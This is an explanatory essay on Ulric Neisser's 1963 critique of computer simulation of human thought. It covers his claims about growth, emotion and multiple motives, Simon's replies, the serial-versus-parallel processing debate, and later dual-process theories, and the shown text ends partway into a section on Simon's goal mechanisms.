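# Ulric Neisser's "The Imitation of Man by Machine" (1963): claims and arguments

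## What was Neisser responding to, and what did he grant to machines?

"The Imitation of Man by Machine" is a five-page article that the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in *Science* in January 1963. It disputes a claim several leading computer researchers were making at the time, that a program could think the way a person does. Neisser wrote that "the view that machines will think as man does reveals misunderstanding of human thought." Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, one of the best-known builders of such programs, quoted this sentence in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), along with Neisser's reasons: human thinking grows over a lifetime, is always tied to emotion, and serves many motives at once.

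Simon called Neisser's views on the subject "perceptive and informed", and Neisser knew the programs at first hand. Born in Germany in 1928, he grew up in the United States and took his doctorate at Harvard in 1956. He became friends there with Oliver Selfridge, a computer scientist at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and worked part time as a consultant in Selfridge's laboratory. Together they worked on Pandemonium, a model of pattern recognition that carried out many operations at the same time, or in parallel. Neisser then ran experiments to show that people search a visual display in parallel too, as his former colleague Ira Hyman recounts in the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology*. Four years after the *Science* article, Neisser published *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), which drew research on perception, attention, memory and problem solving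 into one field. He later lost faith in much of the information-processing research that the book had helped to launch.

### What the programs did

An information-processing theory describes thinking as a sequence of operations on symbols, precisely enough to be written as a computer program. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) said that such a theory should predict how well a problem solver does on a given task, identify the processes and mechanisms the solver uses, and predict the incidental phenomena that accompany problem solving. The last requirement is the strictest. A desk calculator gives the same answers as a person who is good at sums, but a psychologist can't use it to predict where the person will hesitate or go wrong. A simulation program is meant to reproduce how people solve a problem, as well as to solve it.

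Most of these programs worked by search. The programmer supplied a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted moves, and the program looked for a sequence of moves that led from the start to the goal. Long searches were impractical because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly. If every position allows b moves, there are b^d sequences of d moves, so with ten moves to choose from, looking six steps ahead means examining a million sequences, and looking twelve steps ahead means examining a million million. For checkers, Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a report for *Fortune*, put the number of choices in a game at 10^40. A machine that examined a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^23 years to examine them all.

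Programs avoided searching every sequence by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing a solution. If a rule keeps only the three most promising moves out of every ten, the six-step search shrinks from a million sequences to 729, but the program may discard the winning move.

The first famous program of this kind was the Logic Theorist of 1956, which Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation wrote with Simon. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a hostile survey of the field that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote for RAND, reports that the program proved 38 of the 52 theorems the researchers chose. Burck reported that at least one of its proofs was shorter and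 more "elegant" than Russell and Whitehead's.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) followed about two years later and used a method its designers called means-ends analysis. The program compares its present position with the goal, finds a difference, and looks for an operation that would reduce it. If the conditions for that operation do not yet hold, the program treats meeting them as a subproblem and works on it in the same way. GPS solved the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, in which a party must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

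Subproblems of this sort form a hierarchy, which Simon illustrated with a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street. The program calls a smaller program for walking one block, then another for crossing an intersection, and repeats the pair until it reaches the right block. The program for walking a block in turn calls for a step with the left foot and a step with the right. Two features of this design matter for all of Neisser's later objections. It is serial, meaning that the machine carries out one operation, or very few, at a time. It is also single-minded, meaning that every step serves the one goal at the top, because a higher routine called for the step to reach that goal.

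Arthur Samuel of IBM concentrated on learning instead. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, but not their weights. One routine stored past positions and their outcomes, and another adjusted how the program evaluated positions. A later version beat a former Connecticut checkers champion.

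Burck described Samuel's program as a model case of a heuristic program, while Dreyfus denied that it used heuristic search at all. They disagree mostly about what "heuristic" means. The program looked ahead to a certain depth, scored the positions it found there and used the scores to choose a move. Stopping before the end of the game and trusting a score is a rule of thumb with no guarantee, so Burck is right on the definition above. Dreyfus seems to have meant something narrower, the pruning of unpromising branches at each stage, which chess programs needed but checkers programs could do without.

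### Solving a problem and solving it as a person does

None of these successes shows by itself that a program thinks like a person. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all of the same 52 theorems in less than five minutes without using heuristics. If heuristics are what make a program resemble a human reasoner, the less human program did better. Samuel told Burck that his machine won at checkers through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it complete in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

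Newell and Simon understood that they needed another kind of evidence, so they asked people to talk aloud while solving logic problems and compared the transcripts, which they called protocols, with the steps GPS took on the same problems. The two agreed well enough for them to conclude, in 1961, that GPS was "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. There were also mismatches. At one point the human subject applied both forms of a rule together, while GPS went through a separate cycle for each. Newell and Simon suggested that the subject had perhaps processed two things in parallel. At another point the subject went back and corrected an earlier step. They admitted that nothing in GPS corresponded to this, and suggested that the program needed some hindsight about its own past actions. Dreyfus took the mismatches as signs of a different form of thinking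 altogether.

A few discrepancies in a protocol cannot settle that argument, but the method fairly tested the claim of resemblance step by step, and some results supported it. Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT studied how an investment trust officer chose securities, analysed the officer's steps along the lines of GPS, and wrote a program that in several trials predicted the officer's portfolios down to the names and numbers of shares. Burck called its accuracy astonishing. This is better evidence of simulation than a count of theorems, because the program had to match one person's choices, not just make good ones. Even so, a match in the final choices does not show what else was going on in the officer's head.

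### The forecasts of 1957

The confidence of the period is easiest to see in a speech that Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. The text, written jointly with Newell, appeared in print as Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon told the audience that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create", and that in a visible future they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He then made four forecasts, which Dreyfus reprinted in full. Within ten years:

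- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as general descriptions of how such programs behave.

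Simon still stood by all of these predictions in 1964, three years before their deadline. Computer chess was going badly by then. According to AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions, the chess program he had written with Newell and Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and no computer took the world title until Deep Blue in 1997.

Neisser could have accepted the forecasts about chess, mathematics and music without changing his argument, because they concern only what computers would accomplish. His article contradicts the forecast about psychology. If that forecast came true, explanations of human thought would normally take the form of programs, and they would omit whatever the programs left out.

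### What Neisser conceded

In "Pattern Recognition by Machine" (*Scientific American*, 1960), Neisser and Selfridge answered "certainly yes" to the old question of whether a machine can think. But the intelligence of these machines seemed unnatural to them, because it did not come from an orderly development of mental skills and because the machines could not choose for themselves what to think about.

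In passages that Dreyfus quoted, Selfridge and Neisser argued that people constantly receive a confusing mass of data from the senses and pick out the patterns relevant to what they are doing at the moment. They held that the ability to solve problems and prove theorems depends on this kind of perception, and that until programs had it, success in mechanical problem solving would amount to "isolated technical triumphs". The Logic Theorist, for example, received its theorems already written in logical symbols, after people had decided that they were worth proving and how to express them. Programs that recognised hand-printed letters also depended on a programmer to specify which features of a letter to test for. Selfridge and Neisser wrote that no program of the time could generate such features for itself.

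That complaint soon became dated. By 1965 Dreyfus, a critic of the field, could point to a program by Uhr and Vossler that generated and evaluated its own operators, and he judged the problem to be partly soluble. Selfridge and Neisser had not ruled this out. They said only that they could barely guess how anyone would overcome the restriction.

Burck reported a broader concession from Neisser in 1964. Neisser repeated that computer intelligence does not grow, has no basis in emotion and is shallowly motivated, but he added that these defects "do not matter in technical applications", where the criteria for success are relatively simple. A proof either follows from its axioms or does not, and a game of checkers ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so a machine can succeed at either without working as a person would. Neisser reserved his warning for social, military and moral decisions, where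 it is harder to state what counts as a good answer.

Burck also recorded an objection from researchers who thought Neisser was wrong to assume that anybody would want to imitate human thinking in all its complexity. They valued the machine for working accurately and single-mindedly, free of irrelevant emotion. This is a sound point about engineering, and Neisser had already granted most of it. But it does little to defend Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had offered their programs as theories of how people think. A theory of human thinking cannot leave out emotion just because a useful machine works better without it.

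Both enthusiasts and critics tended to confuse the claim that machines can solve hard problems with the claim that the programs of the day solved them as people do. Neisser accepted the first but rejected the second outright, because the characteristics of human thought that he listed were, in the words Simon quoted, "conspicuously absent from existing or contemplated computer programs".

Neisser is least clear about whether a program could ever think as people do. His thesis is about what machines "will" do, and he uses the word "contemplated" to extend his criticism from existing programs to planned ones. Yet his remarks in Burck are about difficulty. He doubted that anyone would soon find a way to program human drives, and he said that a programmer could not "readily" add a multiplicity of motives to a problem solver. Dreyfus went much further, arguing that digital computers cannot perform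 some forms of human information processing and that progress there must await a different sort of machine. Neisser offered no such proof of impossibility, and Simon did not think he had tried to. Simon took the article as a correct description of what the existing programs lacked, and set about supplying it.

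## Why did Neisser think human thought differs from a program?

Simon took Neisser's list of what the programs lacked from page 195 of the *Science* article. Neisser called the three items "fundamental and interrelated":

1. Every piece of human thinking "takes place in, and contributes to, a cumulative process of growth and development".
2. It starts "in an intimate association with emotions and feelings which is never entirely lost".
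3. Nearly everything people do, thinking included, "serves not one but a multiplicity of motives at the same time".

Neisser and the builders of simulation programs disagreed about whether a theory of thinking must account for the fact that people grow up, have feelings and want several things at once. A physicist can describe a falling stone without air resistance and add the air later. Program builders could similarly hope to describe thinking as a process that runs in much the same way whether the thinker is anxious, ambitious or six years old. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that their theory showed that "nothing more need be added to the constitution of a successful problem solver". Neisser could accept this as a claim about success, but he rejected the assumption that thinking can be studied separately from the rest of human life. In Burck's summary, he held that intelligence is not an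 independent faculty. To defend this view, he needed to show that growth, emotion and mixed motives change how thinking works rather than merely accompany it.

### Growth

Neisser claimed that what people can think depends on how they have grown so far, and that thinking in turn changes them. Someone who solves a problem may therefore face the next one with different abilities.

Neisser cited *The Origins of Intelligence in Children*, by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, which gives this idea a mechanism. Routledge describes the theses of its edition, Piaget (1997), *Origin of Intelligence in the Child*, as concerning the formation of sensorimotor schemata and the mechanism of assimilation. A schema is an organised way of acting, such as sucking or grasping. Suppose a baby who can grasp a rattle comes across a ball. She tries the grip she already has, fitting the new object into an old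 way of acting, which is assimilation. The ball is too wide, so she opens her hand further. Piaget called this change in the grip accommodation, and she will use the altered grip on the next object. On this account, reasoning develops out of action as the schemata multiply and combine over many such encounters, until the child can treat the world as a set of lasting objects that act on one another whether or not she is touching them.

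Piaget did not think that children develop just by collecting facts. *Learning Development and Education*, a textbook chapter on Piaget's theory, lists four factors in development: maturation, experience, what other people pass on, and equilibration, the process by which a child restores balance when old ways of thinking fail. A child who lacks the necessary mental structure cannot genuinely learn certain material, however hard a teacher pushes. In Piaget's view, therefore, development explains learning rather than the reverse. The encyclopedia entry *Piaget, Jean* adds that he found children think in qualitatively different ways from adults.

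Most programs of 1963 had nothing like this. Programmers supplied the General Problem Solver's operations in advance. Unless they also added a learning routine, it would start a second attempt at the missionaries and cannibals puzzle exactly as it had started the first.

Samuel's checkers program is the obvious exception. It changed how it judged positions as it took in new ones, which looks like assimilation and accommodation on a small scale. This counts against Neisser only if Piaget was wrong and development is just a great deal of learning. In that case Samuel had made a modest start on it, and the remaining difference was one of degree. But if Piaget was right that development changes the kind of thinking a person can do, the program had not begun to develop, because it only improved the weights for a list of factors that Samuel had supplied. Simon allowed for both possibilities, saying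 that developmental processes played "a small role" in existing simulations and that the gap would be conspicuous even if it proved to be merely quantitative.

### Emotion

Neisser claimed that human thinking starts out mixed with feeling and never fully separates from it. On this view, some feeling remains even when an adult is checking a proof.

Some powerful people of the time thought people should keep emotion out of reasoning. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, quotes the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who said emotion was "a good spur to action" but rarely a good guide to the right action. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told an interviewer in 1963 that "you can never substitute emotion for reason." On this view, a program without emotion avoids one source of mistakes. That may suit a machine for choosing strategies, but a simulation of human thought has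 to reproduce the mistakes too.

Hong also describes a newer theory, on which emotion is a kind of judgement. To be afraid of something is to appraise it as a threat to something one values. If so, a program without emotion lacks one of the ways people assess a situation. Hong takes an example from the mathematician and writer Jacob Bronowski. According to Bronowski, a machine could decide not to repeat an action because it hit someone, since it can calculate the impact, but only a person could decide not to repeat it because it embarrassed someone. Hong places Neisser's remarks "in the same vein". Bronowski's example is weakened by the fact that a programmer could give a machine a list of embarrassing actions. But whoever wrote the list would be drawing on feelings the machine did not have, and the machine could not assess an action that was not on it.

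A mathematician may find one theorem more interesting than another, or feel uneasy about a line of proof before seeing what is wrong with it. Such feelings affect which problems the mathematician takes up and which attempts get dropped. The programs of 1963 had nothing that played this role. The Logic Theorist worked on the theorems its programmers gave it. Burck extended the point to the arts. He attributed the differences among composers such as Mahler and Sibelius mainly to obscure influences, inherited and acquired, that affected how each man's brain worked. This is plausible, but Burck offers no evidence for it.

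The protocol experiments are some evidence against a strong version of Neisser's claim, that emotion shapes every step of human reasoning. GPS had no feelings, yet its steps through a logic problem matched a person's fairly well. But the experimenters had picked the problem and supplied the rules, and the subject had little to lose, so emotion had few chances to affect the reasoning. The match is therefore weak evidence about how the same person would reason about a lawsuit or a sick child.

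### Many motives at once

Simon gave a good example of mixed motives. A speaker trying to inform an audience watches the listeners' faces and postures and adjusts to them, and may also be seeking "to please, to impress, or to earn love". Burck, summarizing Neisser, goes a little further and says that a person's activity serves many motives even when he believes he is concentrating on a single thing.

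Burck connected this with research by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, whose *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) Neisser also cited. The book was a reply to behaviourism, which explained human and animal behaviour as learned responses to stimuli. In the opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, the authors dismiss the idea that human behaviour is a chain of conditioned reflexes. According to the psychologist Lois Bloom, they wanted to describe how an organism's internal picture of its world controls its actions, and they explained this through what the organism knows and a plan for using that knowledge.

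A plan in their sense is a hierarchy that controls the order in which a person carries out a series of operations. Its basic unit is a loop. To drive in a nail, a carpenter checks whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes it if it is not, and repeats this until it is. Striking is a smaller plan with its own checks, one for lifting the hammer and one for bringing it down. Hammering may belong to a plan for putting up a shelf, which may itself belong to a plan for furnishing a room.

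Programs can also have a hierarchy of this kind. Miller, Galanter and Pribram themselves likened a plan to a computer program, and GPS arranged its goals and subgoals in much the same way. Neisser's argument also depends on the claim that a single act can belong to several hierarchies at once. The carpenter may be putting up the shelf to store books, placate his wife and put off doing his taxes. A program that modelled only the first of these purposes would predict a quick job and could not explain the sanding.

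In this way, motives shape thinking itself. They affect which solutions a person will accept, what they notice and when they stop. A theory that gave Simon's speaker only the goal of informing the audience would mispredict the speaker's choice of words and the omission of an awkward fact. The same doubt applies to Clarkson's model of the trust officer. It predicted the officer's purchases, but an officer who also wanted to avoid embarrassment in front of a client might have bought the same shares for partly different reasons. His choices might then differ from the program's when avoiding embarrassment conflicted with his other goals.

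Neisser's claim that human thought serves several motives at once is hard to test. If people can have motives without knowing it, a critic can always attribute another one to them, and no transcript could show that someone had only one purpose. The claim is testable only when an extra motive predicts something that the official goal does not, as in the example of the speaker.

Later researchers who wanted to build minds still accepted the premise. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, begin their list of basic facts with the statement that people have "multiple independent motivators", and they infer that no top-level goal can explain human behaviour. That inference depends on the motivators being independent. If every motive were a means to a single end, such as survival, an ordinary hierarchy with one goal at the top would be enough.

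### How the three connect

The passage that Simon quotes calls the three characteristics interrelated without saying how. Later work suggests at least two links.

Emotion seems to require more than one motive. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, argue that emotions come from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something fulfils or violates one motive, or seems about to, it can disturb the processes that other motives started. For example, when a father reading a report hears his child cry out, his concern for the child interrupts his reading. A machine with only one goal may fail at it, but has no other concern that could interrupt its pursuit of that goal.

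Motives also influence growth, because they direct attention and people learn mostly about what they attend to. Simon gave the example of a hungry rat looking for food in a maze. The rat can also learn where in the maze it will get an electric shock, though the shock has nothing to do with its hunger. An animal that cared only about food would learn less. What a person learns this way can create new fears and interests, which then also direct attention.

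If these links hold, an engineer could not add the missing features one by one. Samuel's program, for example, could learn, but its only goal was to win at checkers, so even years of play would have taught it only what helped it win.

### From what programs lack to what machines will lack

To get from "existing or contemplated" programs to what machines "will" do, Neisser needed two steps, and both are open to challenge.

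The word "contemplated" was too sweeping even in 1963. Wilson (2010), in *Affect and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on unpublished material and finds that early researchers took more interest in emotion than many commentators have assumed. Wilson traces the question back to 1950, when Alan Turing considered whether machine intelligence should resemble a chess player's abstract thinking or a child's developing mind. The MIT Media Lab's *Bibliography from Affective*, a list of works related to computing and emotion, includes K. M. Colby's "Computer simulation of a neurotic process", published in 1963. Simon gave an early version of his theory of emotion as a lecture at Harvard in March of that year, two months after Neisser's article appeared.

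Burck also quotes Newell and Simon on growth. They imagined a very large program that several programmers would build over a long period, and that could modify itself in light of its experience. People in the field had therefore thought about each of the missing features, though none of this shows that anyone had succeeded. Neisser may not have been able to read all of it before he wrote.

The other step, from "nobody has planned it" to "no machine will do it", does not follow from the list. It needs a further premise, such as that growth or emotion cannot take the form of a program, and the passages that Simon, Burck and Hong quote do not supply one. Optimists left a similar gap in their argument. Hong quotes John Kemeny, a mathematician who argued in 1955 that "for every human activity we can conceive of a mechanical counterpart", but being able to conceive of a counterpart does not show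 that anyone can write the program.

Neisser's thesis is stronger as a criticism of how people were measuring progress. A researcher who counts proved theorems and won games, and concludes that machines are getting closer to human thought, assumes that human thought consists of the abilities being counted. If growth, emotion and mixed motives are part of thinking, programs could prove more theorems and win more games for decades without getting any closer to human thought in those respects. This criticism doesn't require proof that machines could never think like people, and it fits his charge that the optimists had misunderstood human thought.

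### The warning about social decisions

If machines really thought as people do, Neisser wrote, "there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men." He thought the danger lay in how they differ from people, because the defects he excused in technical work made a machine unfit for social decisions. Burck reported this conclusion in 1964 without giving a source, and Hong traces the core of the passage to page 197 of the *Science* article. Hong's quotation includes only the phrase "social decisions", while Burck's version also lists business, economic, military, moral and government decisions.

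Neisser's argument concerns how people decide what counts as a good answer. Burck quotes him as saying that the standards in these matters are "as subtle and as multiply motivated as human thinking itself". People judge a new road by its cost, but also by the houses demolished to build it, the view it spoils and who has to live beside it. Burck took a similar case from David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had warned in *Science* that planners might let a computer choose a highway's route from physical factors alone and overlook the ugliness it would create. According to Hong, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had feared a far worse outcome in 1960, in which game-playing machines in charge of nuclear weapons would follow their rules and pursue a nominal victory even if humanity did not survive.

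Burck thought warnings like Johnson and Kobler's had a valid point but were one-sided. They rested on supposition, he wrote, and assumed that people would take the worst possible course. Most computers belonged to businesses, and a firm that handed its judgement over to a machine would soon lose business to smarter competitors. Programming a decision also forced people to state their problem more thoroughly than they ever had. Competition is a reasonable safeguard in ordinary business but a much weaker one in war or government, where there may be no rival to profit from the mistake, or everyone may suffer from it before anyone learns from it.

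Burck also reports Neisser as saying that people expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, but can count on a computer only in situations its programmer anticipated. Taken literally, this is too strong. Samuel did not foresee the positions in which his program beat him, and Wiener held that machines could overcome some of their designers' limitations. Human decision makers also often fail when something unexpected happens.

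The contrast is easier to defend if it concerns the considerations that bear on a decision. Samuel's program handled board positions that he had never seen, but it always played to win. A person playing against a discouraged child might decide to lose, even if no one had listed that possibility in advance.

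## What does "The Multiplicity of Thought" add?

In February 1963, a month after the *Science* article, Neisser published a fourteen-page companion paper, "The Multiplicity of Thought", in the *British Journal of Psychology*. It is about whether the mind works one step at a time or does many things at once. Psych Web's *Two Modes of Thought*, a chapter of an online psychology textbook, quotes several sentences from a "little-noticed 1963 article" by Neisser. The chapter does not name the article, but the subject fits this paper.

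In "The Multiplicity of Thought", Neisser noted that many writers had distinguished two kinds of mental process. One is orderly, easy to describe and under conscious control, as when someone plans a journey. The other is harder to describe and control, and many things go on in it at once. He added that computer programmers also had two designs to choose from, "sequential" and "parallel". He wrote that it "cannot be a coincidence" that the same distinction had appeared in both accounts of thought and programming.

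The distinction was old, as Neisser said. He added the link to programming, which gave a vague word like "intuition" a mechanism that somebody could build and test. His remark about coincidence is less convincing, because any process must do either one thing at a time or several, so the same pair could turn up in any field that describes processes. Neisser had also worked on a parallel program himself, so the distinction had not arisen independently in the two fields. The comparison therefore depends on whether the two designs behave like the two kinds of thought.

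### Two ways to recognise a letter

Suppose someone writes a capital A but leaves a small gap at the top, where the two long strokes should meet. A sequential program runs one test at a time, and each result determines the next test. It might first test whether the long strokes meet at the top. They don't, so it rules out A and moves on to letters such as H, N and U. It then tests whether a bar joins the strokes, finds one, and reports an H.

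This design needs few questions. A series of n yes-or-no questions can separate up to 2^n possibilities, so five well-chosen questions are enough for the 26 capital letters, since 2^5 is 32. But with so few questions, every answer has to be right. A wrong answer puts the program on the wrong branch, and no later question can correct the error.

The parallel alternative is Pandemonium, the model Neisser worked on with Oliver Selfridge. Selfridge called its parts demons. Each feature demon looks for one feature of the letter, and each cognitive demon stands for one letter and adds up the evidence for it. A final demon picks the letter with the most support. If x_i is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, and w_i is the weight that a letter gives to that feature, the letter's score is the sum of all the products w_i × x_i. Here is how this might work for the hurried A, with invented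 weights:

| Feature | Present? | Weight for A | Weight for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the top | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Crossbar | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Long strokes lean together | yes | 2 | 0 |
| Long strokes run parallel | no | 0 | 2 |

A scores 3 and H scores 2, so the program correctly reports an A. The gap counted in favour of H, but the leaning strokes outweighed it. No test depends on the result of another, so an ordinary computer could run them in any order, store the results and add them up at the end.

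In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) gave two reasons for choosing parallel processing. It is often an easier and more "natural" way to handle data, and a set of "quasi-independent modules" is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once in complex ways. For example, to read the handwriting of someone who never closes the top of an A, the program can lower the weight that H gives to a gap and leave everything else alone. Changing the first question of the sequential program would disturb every branch below it. Ease of modification mattered to Selfridge because he meant Pandemonium to learn. He made modest claims about how much it could learn, and did not suggest that it could learn to type just from hearing speech.

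The design also somewhat resembles the brain. According to the textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e* (Sinauer), most vision scientists believe that cells in the striate cortex process raw input from the eye and pass the results to other areas, much as feature demons report to cognitive demons. The textbook warns against drawing the analogy too precisely. This evidence is also about vision, whereas Neisser meant his comparison to cover thinking too.

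### Bruner's analytic and intuitive thinking

According to Psych Web, Neisser matched sequential and parallel processing with what the psychologist Jerome Bruner called analytic and intuitive thinking, respectively. In *The Process of Education* (1960), Bruner wrote that analytic thinking goes a step at a time, often with an explicit plan, and that the thinker can usually report the steps accurately. An intuitive thinker, he wrote, seems to respond to the problem as a whole and reaches an answer, right or wrong, "with little if any awareness of the process".

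"The Multiplicity of Thought" gives a reason to be cautious about Newell and Simon's talk-aloud protocols. Their subjects could report only the steps they were aware of, and on Bruner's description those belong mostly to analytic thinking, the kind a serial program had the best chance of matching. The General Problem Solver could therefore follow a subject's reported steps closely and still leave out whatever made one rule look more promising to the subject than another. The *Science* article listed things the programs lacked, and this paper also suggests why they could still look so human on logic problems.

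However, a lack of awareness does not show that a process is parallel. People may be unable to report their steps because many happened at once, or because they happened one after another too quickly to notice. Bruner's description of what thinkers can report fits either explanation. Neisser's experiments on visual search gave him better evidence for parallel processing in perception.

Psych Web cites brain injuries as further support for the two modes. Some patients cannot consciously recognise any face, yet have a measurable emotional response to familiar ones, while others recognise faces but have no such response. In a study of fear conditioning, a patient with damage near the amygdala could remember which signal came before something unpleasant but had no emotional reaction to the signal. A patient with damage to the hippocampus reacted but could not remember the connection. These cases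 are good evidence that conscious knowledge and emotional response depend on partly separate systems, but they do not show that one system is serial and the other parallel.

### Many processes and many motives

The title "The Multiplicity of Thought" recalls Neisser's claim in *Science* that human activity serves a multiplicity of motives, but running many processes at once is different from having many motives at once. Pandemonium runs many tests at once, all for the single purpose of naming a letter. A woman buying a coat can consider its price, then its warmth, then whether her sister will envy it, so the purchase serves three motives even though she thought about them one at a time. Neither kind of multiplicity implies the other, and Simon relied on this when he proposed giving several goals to a serial program.

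The two ideas fit together well in one respect, because if much mental activity goes on in parallel and outside awareness, some of it could serve motives the person does not notice. Simon's speaker, for example, might register a listener's frown without attending to it, and soften the next sentence. Parallel processing would explain how this is possible, but a serial mind that switched quickly between the topic and the audience might behave the same way.

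### Simon's case for a serial mind

Simon defended the serial view in 1967, in the same article in which he accepted Neisser's list of what the programs lacked. He pointed out that "serial" means little until someone says what counts as one thing and how long a moment lasts. Any serial system can do many things given enough time, and an observer who looks only occasionally cannot tell whether it did them together or in turn. For time, he chose a unit of about a tenth of a second, roughly what the simplest reflex requires. For content, he chose the "chunk", a single familiar symbol such as a digit or a short word. He claimed that the processes at work in any tenth of a second affect only a few chunks, perhaps seven, out of everything in memory. Larger operations are sequences of these small ones, and they can be slow. Memorising a pair of unrelated nonsense syllables, for example, takes about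 30 seconds.

His first argument was that people can attend to only a few chunks at once, as everyday observation and laboratory experiments show. He granted that some activity in the nervous system is unconscious, but held that at least some cognitive processes need attention and compete for it.

Simon's second argument was about design. One part of a system might track a moving ball and store its position in memory, while another part reads that position to steer the hand that will catch the ball. Without information about the reading's age, the second part may send the hand to where the ball used to be. The more often the parts depend on each other, the more precisely something must coordinate their timing, and Simon argued that this coordinator would itself be serial. He gave the example of patting one's head while rubbing one's stomach, which he thought people could do only under the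 guidance of a supervising program. He also claimed that even in extreme schizophrenia a person's personalities alternate rather than operate together, but this confuses schizophrenia with multiple personality.

As Simon specified, the design argument applies only to parts that depend heavily on one another. Pandemonium avoids most of the difficulty because its feature demons do not exchange information. The only coordination it needs is to delay scoring until the tests have finished. Selfridge had favoured nearly independent modules because parts that interact closely are hard to manage, which is much the same reason Simon distrusted parallel systems. Coordination also does not always need a supervisor. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs can keep in step by feeling each other's pull.

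The argument from attention is stronger, but it mainly concerns the kind of thinking that Neisser also regarded as sequential. Simon's use of chunks as units narrows the disagreement further. A letter is a familiar symbol, so it counts as one chunk, and his claim doesn't specify how the mind recognises it. Dozens of feature tests could run in parallel within one of his steps. A mind could therefore produce its symbols in parallel and reason with them serially, which would fit both Simon's evidence and Neisser's experiments on visual search.

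Neisser and Simon would still disagree about intuition. If a mathematician sees that a proof will work before finding the steps, Neisser's comparison implies that many processes have combined to produce the judgement. Simon could reply that she ran through a short series of steps without noticing. He discussed a similar case, a cyclist holding a conversation. A beginner keeps breaking off to attend to the road, but a skilled cyclist rarely does. On Simon's account, the skilled cyclist divides time between the two activities under a single program whose goal is to talk while staying upright. Someone who accepted Neisser's two modes could say instead that balancing no longer needs attention and now runs alongside the talk, and watching the cyclist would not show which account is right.

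Simon regarded the question as open. He said his article was largely motivated by discussions of serial and parallel processing with his colleague Walter Reitman, who was developing a highly parallel model called ARGUS. Simon thought it was too early to judge whether ARGUS could simulate human thought. He also allowed that the mind must monitor for urgent events more or less in parallel with its main task, but added that a single serial processor might do this by switching rapidly between the two.

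### Later two-process theories

Psychologists later developed many theories that divide thinking into two kinds. The best known is in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which contrasts a fast, intuitive and emotional System 1 with a slower and more logical System 2. Psych Web presents such theories as rediscoveries of the distinction that Neisser and Bruner had drawn. That seems fairer than calling Neisser their founder, because Evans and Stanovich (2013), two leading dual-process theorists, report that such theories first developed independently in different fields and that attempts to connect them came later.

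The prominent psychologist Steven Sloman (not the Sloman who wrote about emotions in robots) listed "The Multiplicity of Thought" among his references in 1996, when he argued that people have two systems of reasoning. One is associative and works by similarity, and the other follows rules. His evidence included cases in which a person holds two contradictory beliefs at once, as when a whale still seems like a fish to someone who knows it is a mammal.

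Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, replied that Sloman had drawn the distinction too loosely, and suggested sharpening it by referring to explicit models of each kind of processing. Neisser had taken a step in that direction by comparing the two modes to program designs. But Pandemonium shows that the line is hard to draw. Its scoring looks associative because it measures how closely a mark resembles each letter, yet an instruction like "add one point to H if there is a gap at the top" is plainly a rule.

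Later theorists have also moved away from defining the two kinds of thought as serial and parallel. Evans and Stanovich distinguish the more reflective kind, which they call Type 2, by its support for hypothetical thinking and its heavy use of working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. Their account keeps something of Simon's narrow span of attention, but it no longer requires intuitive processes to be parallel.

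Kahneman's version also fits awkwardly with "The Imitation of Man by Machine." Kahneman makes emotion a mark of the fast system, but in that paper Neisser held that slow, careful reasoning has an emotional side too, which a division between a feeling system and a logical one would hide.

De Neys's *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2022) objects to the assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce responses of their own, a criticism that also applies to Neisser's pairing. For example, both letter-reading programs report an A when given a neatly written A, so the answer alone does not show which design produced it. To tell whether a person reached a conclusion by intuition or step by step, a psychologist needs other evidence, such as how long the person took or what kinds of mistake they make when the handwriting is poor.

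## Can a program be given growth, emotion and many motives?

Simon thought a program could have at least emotion and multiple motives. In 1967 he agreed that Neisser had described the existing simulation programs correctly, but he proposed mechanisms for both and left growth to another paper. He said he was discussing how people behave, not what computers can do, so his mechanisms are an answer to Neisser only if people work roughly as he proposed.

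### Goals that end, wait and overlap

A mind that does one thing at a time must be able to stop doing it. Simon listed four ways a routine can end: it reaches its goal, finds a result that is good enough (he called this "satisficing"), runs out of time, or runs out of methods to try. A chess program might satisfice by looking for checkmate but settling for any move that wins a pawn.

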